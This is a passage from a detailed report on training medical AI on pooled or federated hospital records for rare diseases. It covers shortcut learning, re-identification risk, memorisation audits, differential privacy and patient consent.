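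Some developers created an even stronger shortcut by taking sick and healthy patients from different sources. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and cautions that testing at an outside hospital may not expose them, because the same shortcuts can work there. Combining rare-disease cases from a registry with healthy patients from a local hospital carries the same risk. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists scanners, imaging protocols and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts.

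### How often did added data hurt?

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. They trained a model on one hospital's images, added a second hospital's, and tested both versions on new images from the two hospitals. They repeated this for every pair of hospitals and for nine labels, such as pneumonia, which made 108 settings.

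The team scored each model by its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. In 47 of the 108 settings (43 per cent), this score fell after they added the second hospital's data, even though the test included that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images the same, the share of settings where it fell rose to 51 per cent.

In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others, which is strong evidence that the model had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. The other ten may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with few cases can make a model less likely to predict the disease at any hospital, so it misses more cases without using a shortcut.

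The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that identifying the hospital helps a model more when the disease is hard to detect. Many rare diseases would fall into that group.

The usual remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until both hospitals have the same rate. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. It made the model worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding data had already helped, probably because it discarded so many images. In the example above, the second hospital would keep its 200 pneumonia cases and only 467 of its 9,800 other images.

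### Choosing which hospitals to add

Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off. More patients make a model's estimates steadier, but patients from a very different hospital pull those estimates away from the true values for the local hospital. Added data help when the first effect is larger. In their tests on predicting deaths in intensive care, adding data from one hospital raised ROC-AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

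They looked for a way to predict this before training the full model. Their best measure used a simple program trained to guess which of two hospitals a patient's record came from. The more often it guesses correctly, the more the hospitals differ. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer.

A model trained on one hospital's 1,500 patients had a ROC-AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. These differences are small given that the model was tested on 400 patients, few of whom died. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between the measure and the change in performance was −0.30. The measure can help rank candidate hospitals, but it only weakly predicts the result for any one pair.

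Hospitals could calculate this measure for a rare disease because it uses all their patients, not just the few with the disease. However, two hospitals may have similar patients overall but diagnose or treat the rare disease differently.

### Three health systems and 122,251 intensive-care stays

Burkhart and colleagues tested pooling on a larger scale, with 22,000 stays from Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern and 34,495 from Boston. They trained a model to predict the next event in a patient's record, as Comet does, and used it to turn each patient's first 24 hours into a list of numbers. For each of 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator, they trained a simple classifier on those lists. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, directly on the records.

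The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the 12 outcomes and three systems. The researchers trained one version of the event model on the data once and another five times.

| Model | Trained at the same system | Trained at another system | Trained on all three systems' pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Event model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

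Pooling gave Chicago more than five times as much data but raised the best model's score only from 0.810 to 0.816. The PR-AUC rose from 0.341 to 0.354.

The event model, which performed best, lost 0.025 when moved to another system, compared with 0.079 for LightGBM. Some of that advantage may come from the test design, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have trained the event model's final classifiers on the receiving system's own patients, whereas they moved LightGBM without retraining it. If so, the result shows that the event model adapts well when a hospital has local cases to train on, which hospitals lack for rare diseases.

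Federated averaging scored 0.011 to 0.024 below training on the central pool, depending on the system. That gap is small, but so was the gain from pooling. The federated model averaged 0.781, slightly below the 0.787 for one-pass models that each system trained alone. FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining updates, lost at least 0.13 at every system. The hospitals did not need to exchange models often, since the average score rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with fifty.

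Burkhart and colleagues trained each system's model on smaller samples of its own stays and compared it with a federated model trained on the other two systems' data. The federated model usually performed better when the local samples were smallest. Local models caught up at roughly 3,000 stays, though the number varied between systems and was sometimes higher for PR-AUC.

Any large hospital can collect 3,000 intensive-care stays, but no hospital has that many patients with a rare disease. The forty hospitals in the invented example have only 800 between them. If the same pattern held for rare diseases, a hospital with 20 patients would remain at the stage where outside data help most. But the pattern comes from adult intensive-care patients with all kinds of illness, and the turning point for a rare disease could be quite different.

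### The rarest outcomes in the study

The appendix lists results for each outcome, including some that few patients developed. The table shows the five-pass model's results for the three rarest outcomes, averaged over the three systems.

| Outcome after the first 24 hours | Share of patients | ROC-AUC, own system | ROC-AUC, pooled | PR-AUC, own system | PR-AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low sodium | 0.2% | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
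| Very low potassium | 0.6% | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Very high sodium | 0.9% | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.157 | 0.188 |

Pooling did not help with the rarest outcome, very low sodium. Chicago's ROC-AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.835, Northwestern's rose from 0.695 to 0.711 and Boston's stayed at 0.754. But the three test sets probably contained only about 50 cases in all, so these changes could easily be due to chance. Two versions of the Northwestern model, one trained longer, scored 0.859 and 0.739 on the same Chicago patients. The results for very high sodium were more encouraging, as both scores rose at all three systems.

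These results neither support nor contradict the case for pooling data on rare diseases. A sodium level below the cut-off is a rare event among patients with many different illnesses, and a hospital can learn much of the background from its other patients. But a rare disease may have signs that appear in no other patients' records.

Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from pooling in another large test, *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*. They combined seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Instead of converting the records to a common data model, they turned them into text and used a language model to translate Dutch and German words into English. The pooled model beat models trained on single datasets across ten kinds of prediction, and further training on a few local patients improved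 it again. These were also intensive-care predictions, so the disagreement with Burkhart and colleagues is about how much pooling helps large hospitals, not whether it helps with rare diseases.

### Adapting a shared model to each hospital

One remedy is to continue training the shared model on the receiving hospital's records. Guo, Fries and colleagues (*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, 2024) took models trained at Stanford to Beth Israel and to a children's hospital in Toronto. According to Burkhart and colleagues, the models quickly matched the best local performance after further training on local data.

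Hospitals can also build this into federated learning. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a method in which hospitals share most layers of a network but each keeps its own final layers. Another method penalises a hospital's model for moving too far from the shared one. Separate final layers suit a common disease better than a rare one, because a hospital with no cases would have nothing to train them on.

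If hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, a much simpler adjustment may be enough. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues multiply the model's predicted odds by the local odds of the outcome and divide by its odds in the training data. Suppose the pooled pneumonia model gives a patient at the second hospital a risk of 40 per cent. Pneumonia appeared in 16 per cent of the training images but 2 per cent of this hospital's. The adjusted odds are (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.16 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.07, which is a risk of about 7 per cent.

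This adjustment needs only one local number and no retraining. In the five comparisons where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, it cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.061 to 0.037. But it cannot remove a shortcut, because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. If the model already detects which hospital the data came from and has lowered its estimates to match the local rate, the adjustment lowers them a second time.

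### Giving similar hospitals more weight

*FedCARE* (2026) describes a federated method that gives more weight to updates from hospitals whose models behave alike. In *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, which trains separate models on each hospital's data and on the pooled data, then uses a small sample from the receiving hospital to decide how much weight to give each model's predictions.

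In simulations with moderate differences between hospitals, this method had a prediction error of 0.016 with 25 local patients, compared with 0.028 for a model trained on those patients alone. With 150 local patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008, respectively. With no local patients, the method did no better than ordinary pooling, and it did worse when the hospitals differed a lot. On real data from ten dementia research centres, it matched or beat ordinary pooling at nine.

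A hospital's 20 patients with the invented disease are slightly fewer than the smallest sample in the simulations, even before the hospital sets any of them aside for testing.

### Reporting results for each hospital

An average over all hospitals can hide a poor result at one of them. In ARMD-Predict, the model for one antibiotic in inpatients' respiratory samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.825 overall, but 0.70 to 0.85 at individual hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a way to set uncertainty margins that accounts for missing data. The method's gains were smaller for all three kinds of model when measured within each of 76 hospitals than across all patients together.

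Some hospitals have too few cases for a score of their own. Developers could instead compare each patient who has the disease only with patients without it at the same hospital, then combine these comparisons across all forty hospitals. A model that had learned only to recognise the specialist centre would then score 0.5 rather than 0.92.

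## Can a patient be identified from the pool or from the model?

Someone who gets hold of pooled records can often pick out a patient with a rare disease, even if the hospitals have removed the names. Extracting the same information from a trained model is much harder. Two audits of models trained on many hospital records found little evidence that an outsider could recover a particular patient's diagnosis, but the risk is greater for models trained on few patients.

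### Why removing names does not hide rare patients

A region of 10 million people would have about 200 patients with the invented disease. Suppose a research dataset gives each patient's sex, home district (one of ten) and age (in one of nine bands). There are 180 possible combinations, with an average of about one patient each. If the patients were spread across the combinations at random, about 66 of the 200 would be the only patient with theirs, and another 73 would share theirs with only one other patient.

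A neighbour who knew that a man in his forties had the disease would therefore have a good chance of finding his record. The neighbour already knows the diagnosis, so the harm comes from the rest of the record, which might mention a psychiatric admission or an HIV test. A disease that affects 1 person in 20 would have 500,000 patients in the region, or about 2,800 per group, so the same three facts would not single anyone out.

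Names can also remain in doctors' and nurses' notes, because the software that removes them misses some. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained program that found only 39 per cent of the names in nursing notes it had not been trained on. Simpler programs that look names up in a dictionary found 97 per cent.

### k-anonymity and its cost

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Quasi-identifiers are details such as age, sex and district that don't name a patient but can help identify one. Someone who knows that a patient belongs to a group of k records has a 1 in k chance of guessing which record is the patient's.

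The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada accept a chance of up to 0.09 that a patient could be identified from the clinical-trial documents they publish, which means groups of at least 11, according to *Rare Disease Clinical Data Sharing* (2025) by PHUSE, an international association of people who work with clinical-trial data. The US agency that runs Medicare also suppresses any count of fewer than 11 patients, according to *PrivMeSA* (2026).

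A dataset of 200 patients can be split into at most 18 groups of 11 or more. Sex and nine age bands make 18 groups, so the hospitals would have to leave out the districts, and nearly half the groups would probably still be too small. Sex and three age bands would give six groups averaging about 33 patients, but researchers could no longer see whether the disease differs between districts or between people in their twenties and their thirties. A hospital with only 20 patients could not report their sex, because it could not form two groups of 11.

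Pooling makes patients harder to identify. Dividing a pool of 800 patients by sex and nine age bands would leave an average of about 44 in each group, provided that the dataset did not show which hospital each patient attended.

Data holders can instead delete records that fall into small groups. PHUSE warns that this can remove almost everything about some kinds of patient, such as people over 80 or members of a minority ethnic group. Some identifying details are also the ones researchers most need. In Huntington's disease, for example, the number of repeats in a patient's gene is related to the age at which symptoms begin, so making either one less precise could ruin a study.

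Even large groups do not hide what their members have in common. If all 11 people in a group have HIV, an attacker who knows someone is in the group learns that the person has HIV without finding out which record is theirs. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different values of any sensitive detail. A dataset about a single disease can't meet that rule for the diagnosis.

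### Measured risks

Patients with rare diseases often look for one another online, which gives an attacker a starting point for identifying them. Gow, Moffatt and Blackport (2020), in *Participation in patient support forums may put rare disease patient data*, collected public information about 80 members of American support groups for eight rare diseases. They estimated how many people in the country shared each patient's disease, age, sex, marital status and first three digits of the ZIP code, details that often remain in de-identified records.

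For 74 per cent of the patients, the estimate was fewer than five people. For 57.5 per cent it was fewer than one, so the patient was probably the only such person in the United States. The risk depended heavily on how rare the disease was. Among the 20 patients with the most common of the eight diseases, 25 per cent were in groups of fewer than five. None of the 10 patients with multiple sclerosis, which is not rare, was in such a group.

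These are estimates, because Gow and colleagues did not try to find the patients in real medical data, which would have breached the patients' privacy. They chose people who had already posted their stories and collected the information by hand, which took a lot of time for the rarest diseases. A language model could now do much of that work.

Their suggested remedies include merging the codes for rare diseases into broader ones. That would hide patients but also recreate the problem with ICD codes that ORPHAcodes were meant to solve.

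*Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using the records of 1.9 million patients from 38 Paris hospitals. It simulated an attacker who knew a patient's sex, date of birth, hospitals, admission and discharge dates, and any date of death. With access to the whole dataset and its true dates, this attacker could identify 94 per cent of patients.

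Giving researchers only the patients they need reduces this risk, unless the attacker knows who is included. The attacker's chance of success is the chance that the dataset contains the target multiplied by the chance that the target's record is unique. For datasets limited to one disease, the median success rate was 0.8 per cent when the attacker chose a target at random from all the hospitals' patients, and 100 per cent when the attacker knew that the target was in the dataset.

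For a rare disease, an attacker often knows that a particular person is in the dataset. Anyone who has heard that a person has the invented disease and attends one of the Paris hospitals can assume that a dataset of all patients with the disease at those hospitals includes that person.

Cohen and colleagues also shifted dates by a random amount for each patient. Shifts of up to 7 days barely affected weekly counts of flu and bronchiolitis, and survival estimates for pancreatic cancer remained reliable with shifts of up to 100 days if all of a patient's medical dates moved by the same amount. But making most records hard to single out required changes large enough to distort some results. For instance, changing birth dates by up to 1,000 days badly distorted the ages of the bronchiolitis patients, most of whom were children.

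### Current guidance

Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no standard method for measuring all of these risks together, and they propose one in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*.

PHUSE recommends judging rare-disease data case by case instead of refusing to share it. Its guidance concerns trial data on platforms similar to secure data environments, where researchers also sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The risk there is

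risk = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they do.

If the chance of a re-identification attempt is 0.3, groups of about 3 keep the overall risk near 0.09. For especially sensitive data, PHUSE suggests a limit of 0.05, which requires groups of about 6 under the same assumption, or 20 if the data are public. These figures depend on the chance of an attempt, which data holders can only guess.

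PHUSE also considers researchers who recognise someone by accident. If a researcher has 150 acquaintances, the chance that at least one has the invented disease is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^150, or about 0.3 per cent. However, the researchers most interested in a rare disease are often the doctors who treat it. PHUSE argues that a doctor who recognised a patient in trial data would learn nothing new. That argument is less reassuring for pooled hospital records, which might include an admission elsewhere that the patient chose not to mention.

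The guidance also advises data holders to leave out data the study does not need and to check researchers' publications for charts that reveal individuals. For small studies of extremely rare diseases, it says no calculation of this kind will work and suggests alternatives such as federated access.

### What a model can retain

An attacker who already has some of a person's record can test whether developers used it to train a model, even though the model contains no list of patients. This is called membership inference. Models tend to fit their training records better than new ones, so unusual confidence about a record suggests that it was in the training data.

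Finding out that a person's record was in a model's training data reveals their diagnosis if the model was trained only on people with one rare disease. If the model was trained on everyone at a large hospital, it reveals little more than that the person was a patient there.

Memorisation is a model's retention of details of individual training patients, as opposed to general patterns. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a precise definition for labels, such as a diagnosis. Imagine training a model many times with a patient's record and many times without it. Then

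memorisation = chance of the correct label with the record − chance of the correct label without it.

If the model diagnoses the patient correctly 95 per cent of the time when the training data include the patient's record and 30 per cent when they do not, the value is 0.65. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the value passes a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

### Why learning rare cases can require memorising them

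Feldman's main argument is that a model sometimes has to memorise individual cases to be as accurate as possible. Suppose that one of a hospital's 20 patients with the invented disease has the rash from the earlier example. The rash may be a sign that future patients will share, or it may come from a new detergent, and one case isn't enough to tell which. A model that learns from the case has memorised one person's label, but a model that ignores it may miss every later patient whose main sign is the rash.

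When a dataset contains many such single examples, and enough of them represent real groups, the most accurate approach is to learn from all of them, including the misleading ones. Feldman calculates the effect of not doing so for data with 50,000 kinds of case, where the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only one of their kind. The best possible method has an error rate of about 15 per cent, and a method that does not fit those single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

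The proof covers cases where the label can't be worked out from the rest of the data. It also concerns labels, so it does not imply that an accurate model must be able to reproduce whole records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and text support the argument, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

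Memorising wrong hospital labels does no good if there are many of them. In the earlier example, 100 of the 120 patients with the disease code did not have the disease.

Pooling can reduce a model's need to memorise individual patients. With about 40 patients with such a rash among the 800, a model could learn the connection even if the developers left out any one of them. But for a disease that affects 1 person in a million, the forty hospitals would have only about two such patients.

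### The 2025 audit: predicting sensitive diagnoses

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on the Boston hospital records in MIMIC-IV to predict how a patient's history continues. The researchers assumed an attacker who could send the model part of a record but could not inspect its weights.

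In the main test, the team gave the model a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, after removing codes directly related to the sensitive condition. The model generated many continuations, and the team flagged the patient if more than 30 per cent of them contained the sensitive diagnosis.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Share of patients | ROC-AUC, age only | ROC-AUC, 10 codes | ROC-AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Share of those flags that were right |
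|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody and was almost useless to an attacker. Its predictions were much better with 50 codes from the patient's hospital record, but it still flagged only 2 to 11 per cent of the patients who had a diagnosis. An attacker who has those codes already knows a great deal about the patient.

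A correct prediction does not prove memorisation, because the model is meant to predict diagnoses from other facts. In one case, the record included a very low count of certain immune cells, and the model predicted HIV. A doctor who had never seen the patient might suspect the same from that count.

In a more worrying case, the record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department, and 31 per cent of the continuations included alcohol abuse. Heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so this too could be a general pattern.

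To separate the two explanations, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the test again. If a prediction depends on one remembered person, it should change sharply when the age changes slightly. In the examples they show, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages. They also tried membership inference on 10,000 records. The model was slightly more confident about the training patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

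Patients over 85, about 5 per cent of the dataset, are easier to identify because there are fewer of them. The ROC-AUC for their sensitive diagnoses was 0.47 to 0.57, close to chance, and the model flagged none. But few of these patients had such diagnoses, so the test could easily have missed a small leak.

The team then gave the model an age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, produced high predictions of a sensitive condition. Each code is practically a diagnosis of the condition, so these cases are weak evidence of memorisation. They do show that memorisation is hard to test for with real diagnoses, which are nearly always related to something else in the record.

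### The 2026 audit: planted random labels

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, dealt with this difficulty by comparing training patients with patients outside the training set and by planting information that no one could predict from medical knowledge. Their model had 49.5 million weights and was trained on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV.

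In one test, researchers used 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 others with the same diagnosis. They gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other training record, left out the depression code, and generated 20 continuations for each patient. Depression appeared in 16.4 per cent of the continuations for training patients and 16.8 per cent for the others, so the model was no better at guessing the diagnosis of someone in its training data. For patients without depression, the diagnosis appeared in 11 to 12 per cent of continuations, about the same as the share of all patients who had it.

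Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random A or B to the end of each patient's record. These planted labels are called canaries. The letter has nothing to do with the patient's health, so a model can recover it only by memorising it.

| Model | ROC-AUC, training patients | ROC-AUC, patients not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 228,508 patients, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
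| 228,508 patients, at its most accurate | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 patients, deliberately overfitted | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The score of 0.549 is reliably above chance (95 per cent interval 0.547 to 0.551), but it is far too low for an attacker to learn much about an individual from it.

The model trained on 1,000 patients recovered the letters perfectly. Stibbe and colleagues had deliberately overfitted it to their data to check that the audit would detect strong memorisation.

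### What the audits imply for a model trained on 800 patients

The 800 patients with the invented disease are close in number to the 1,000 used to train the overfitted model, so memorisation on this scale is possible. A model trained on those 800 would not necessarily memorise them all. A careful developer would choose a model with fewer weights or adapt one trained elsewhere, and would stop training once results on other patients stopped improving. But a shortage of patients makes memorisation harder to avoid, because the developer has few spare patients for deciding when to stop.

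A large model does not necessarily protect patients with rare conditions either. On average, four or five in 228,508 people would have the invented disease. Even if the model had memorised all of them completely, the average score would still round to 0.549, so neither audit can rule this out.

Developers could audit their own models before release by planting random labels in them, although this means training a second model. With 800 patients, the margin of error on a ROC-AUC of 0.5 is about 0.04, so the audit would detect strong memorisation but might miss a leak with a ROC-AUC as low as 0.549. With one hospital's 20 patients, the margin is about 0.26, so the audit would clearly detect only near-perfect recovery of the labels.

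The risk also depends on who can use the model and how. An attacker who has the weights can do more than one who can only send prompts. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can reconstruct training images from a model's released weights. Restricting a rare-disease model to staff at the hospitals that trained it is therefore safer than publishing it.

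### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update but places no limit on what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results,

*P*(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result without the person) + δ

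and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The "result" can be a published count or a whole trained model. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that nothing about the model can raise that estimate above 73 per cent. With an ε of 10, the limit is 99.995 per cent, which guarantees almost no protection. Real attackers usually do much worse than the worst case, so a large ε can still help in practice. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* describes the choice of ε as a matter of policy, because technical tests can measure the losses at each setting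 but can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

The definition also depends on what counts as one person's records. If the hospitals have not linked their records, a patient who attended two of them counts as two people and gets weaker protection. Developers can instead protect a whole hospital's participation, but that requires hiding many patients at once. If one specialist centre had most of the patients with a disease, this would prevent the model from learning most of what it otherwise could about that disease.

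### Why clipping and noise erase small groups first

Differential privacy adds random noise to results, and the simplest case is a count. With an ε of 1, the noisy count is within 3 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time. That hardly matters if the true count is 800, but a true count of 3 might come out as anything from 0 to 6.

The usual method during training is to calculate how each patient's record would change the model's weights, then shrink any change larger than a fixed limit to that limit, which is called clipping. The program then adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the model.

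Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise is typically about 1. In one training step, the records of 500 patients with heart failure each raise a certain weight by 0.1. Their total is 50, so the noise makes little difference. The same step includes one patient with the invented disease, whose record would raise the weight for that disease by 5 because the model's prediction for this patient is badly wrong. Clipping reduces the change to 1, and noise of about the same size obscures it. Patients with rare diseases lose more from clipping because the model has more to learn from them, and more from noise because few other patients change the model in the same way.

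Pooling should help, because if forty hospitals join and each training step uses the same fraction of the patients, forty times as many people with the disease contribute while the noise stays the same. However, pooling does not help a patient whose case is unique. This follows from Feldman's result, because a method with strong differential privacy cannot memorise individual labels, and some rare cases can only be learned by memorising them.

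### Clinical evidence on differential privacy

Early results were discouraging. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. With strong privacy, the ROC-AUC of a simple model for predicting death fell from 0.82 to 0.60, and the average for 14 findings on chest X-rays fell from 0.84 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Hernia, the least common of the 14, had the best score without privacy, at 0.98, but no finding scored above 0.54 with strong privacy.

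Suriyakumar and colleagues also measured how much each group's training records helped predictions for other patients. Under strong privacy protection, Black patients' records helped much less with predictions for other Black patients. Standard fairness scores did not show this, probably because the models by then predicted poorly for everyone.

Their X-ray results probably exaggerate how much privacy protection lowers the model's score. The score had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which gives no meaningful protection, so much of the drop must have come from how they trained the model.

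Later work has done better. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that models often remained clinically useful at an ε of about 10, especially for images. At an ε of about 1, accuracy often fell substantially, with the largest drops in small or varied datasets. For example, Riess and colleagues' model for brain scans was 90.1 per cent accurate without differential privacy, 90 per cent at an ε of 10 and 81.6 per cent at an ε of 1.

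The starting weights make a big difference to a network's performance. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets and trained the same kind of network from different starting weights. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for five findings that all the datasets recorded.

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε of at most 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.118 |
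| Trained on ordinary labelled photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.178 |
| Trained on unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.125 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.051 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays, with privacy for those patients too | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.073 |

A network that can already read chest X-rays needs to learn less from the protected patients, so its performance drops less. This advantage was largest in the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, the score of the network pretrained on ordinary photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594, while the score of the one pretrained on chest X-rays fell from 0.943 to 0.905.

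In the fourth row of the table, the patients whose X-rays were used to train the starting weights get no protection. Protecting them too lowers the score to 0.772, which is still better than starting from weights trained on photographs.

These results don't settle the question for rare diseases, because the five findings are common and the team compared groups by age and sex, not by how rare a condition was. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only a minority of studies checked fairness between groups, and several of those reported that privacy widened the gaps. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends that developers report results for each hospital and subgroup alongside ε. For a disease with 800 patients, the approach in the table's fourth row looks the most promising, using starting weights trained on patients with more common conditions.

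### Theft and misuse

An attacker may not need any of these methods. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, an American medical claims processor, by using stolen login details on a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people, more than half the country's population. Smaller thefts can do more harm to each victim. In Finland in 2020, a criminal who had stolen therapy notes from the company Vastaamo demanded money from individual patients.

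People with permission to use the data can also misuse it, as the UK Biobank case showed. The attacker in Cohen and colleagues' simulation is either an approved user or someone with an approved user's login. PHUSE considers a breach unlikely on a well-controlled platform, but that judgement assumes the controls work.

A central pool changes the size of a breach more than its likelihood. Suppose every computer system has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. With forty separate hospitals, there is a 55 per cent chance of at least one breach a year, but each breach exposes only about 20 patients with the invented disease. A central pool has a 2 per cent chance of a breach that exposes all 800. Either way, the expected number of patients exposed is 16 a year. But the hospitals still need their own records to treat people, so the pool adds a second copy and doubles that number to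 32.

The pool may have better security than an ordinary hospital, which would reduce the added risk. Its records also lack names, so they are less useful to a blackmailer than a hospital's own files. But linkage makes each record longer and easier to recognise, and a thief would ignore the agreements that forbid researchers to identify patients. Federated learning avoids the second copy of the records, but it gives all forty hospitals a copy of the model, so a breach at any one of them could expose whatever the model has memorised about patients at the others.

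## Must patients agree, and can they withdraw?

Some projects that use hospital records need each patient's agreement, some use the records unless a patient objects, and others use them without asking once an ethics committee or legal authority has approved. Asking first gives patients the most control, but it leaves out many who would have agreed. A hospital can usually delete the record of a patient who withdraws later, but removing what a trained model learned from that record is much harder.

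### Four approaches to consent

Under specific consent, a patient agrees to one study described to them, such as a model for diagnosing one disease. *AI, Big Data and rare diseases* (2026), an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, makes a strong case for this kind of control. It argues that patients rarely hear about future uses when hospitals collect their data, and that consent should be ongoing, especially before anyone sells health data processed by AI. It also warns that people with rare diseases may share data out of solidarity or urgency and get little in return.

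Under broad consent, a patient agrees to a range of future research, usually on condition that a committee reviews each request. Researchers favour this because nobody can describe in advance every model that might use the data. With specific consent, the forty hospitals would have to contact all 800 patients with the invented disease again for each new project. The drawback of broad consent is that patients agree to uses nobody has thought of yet.

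Some forms combine the two. *The creation of an adaptable informed consent form for research purposes* (Landi, Mimouni and colleagues, 2024) presents a template for European rare-disease registries, written with patients' representatives. Patients consent to joining the registry, then choose whether to allow commercial use, transfer of their data outside the EU and links to other databases, and whether to be contacted about new studies and told of unexpected findings about their health. They can refuse all five and still join. An American company that wanted to train a commercial model on linked records would need the first three permissions. If 80 per cent of patients gave each one, and their answers were independent, about 410 of the 800 would give all three.

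Under an opt-out, hospitals use patients' records unless they object. The records then include people who would never get round to returning a consent form, and staff are saved a lot of work. Patients keep real control only if they know that they can object and how.

The last approach is use without consent after ethical or legal approval, as with the Boston records in MIMIC-IV. It is easiest to justify when asking patients is impractical or would spoil the research. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch code of conduct that normally expects consent but allows exceptions. Researchers may do without it if asking would burden the patient too much (someone who is dying, for example), if the group is too large, or if the people who replied would be too few or too unrepresentative to give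 reliable results. Patients can still object to this use of their records.

Privacy campaigners respond that exceptions like these tend to spread. medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that some people see AI as an excuse to use NHS data however they like, and that researchers are working around patients' choices. The concern is partly practical, because patients who think their refusal will not count have less reason to trust the next project.

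### One French patient, two sets of rules

Beluffi-Marin and colleagues describe the French system for rare eye diseases, which uses both opt-out and opt-in. For the national rare-disease database, which hospitals fill through BaMaRa, patients are informed and may object, but they do not have to sign anything. The same rule applies to FREDD, the specialised database for eye diseases.

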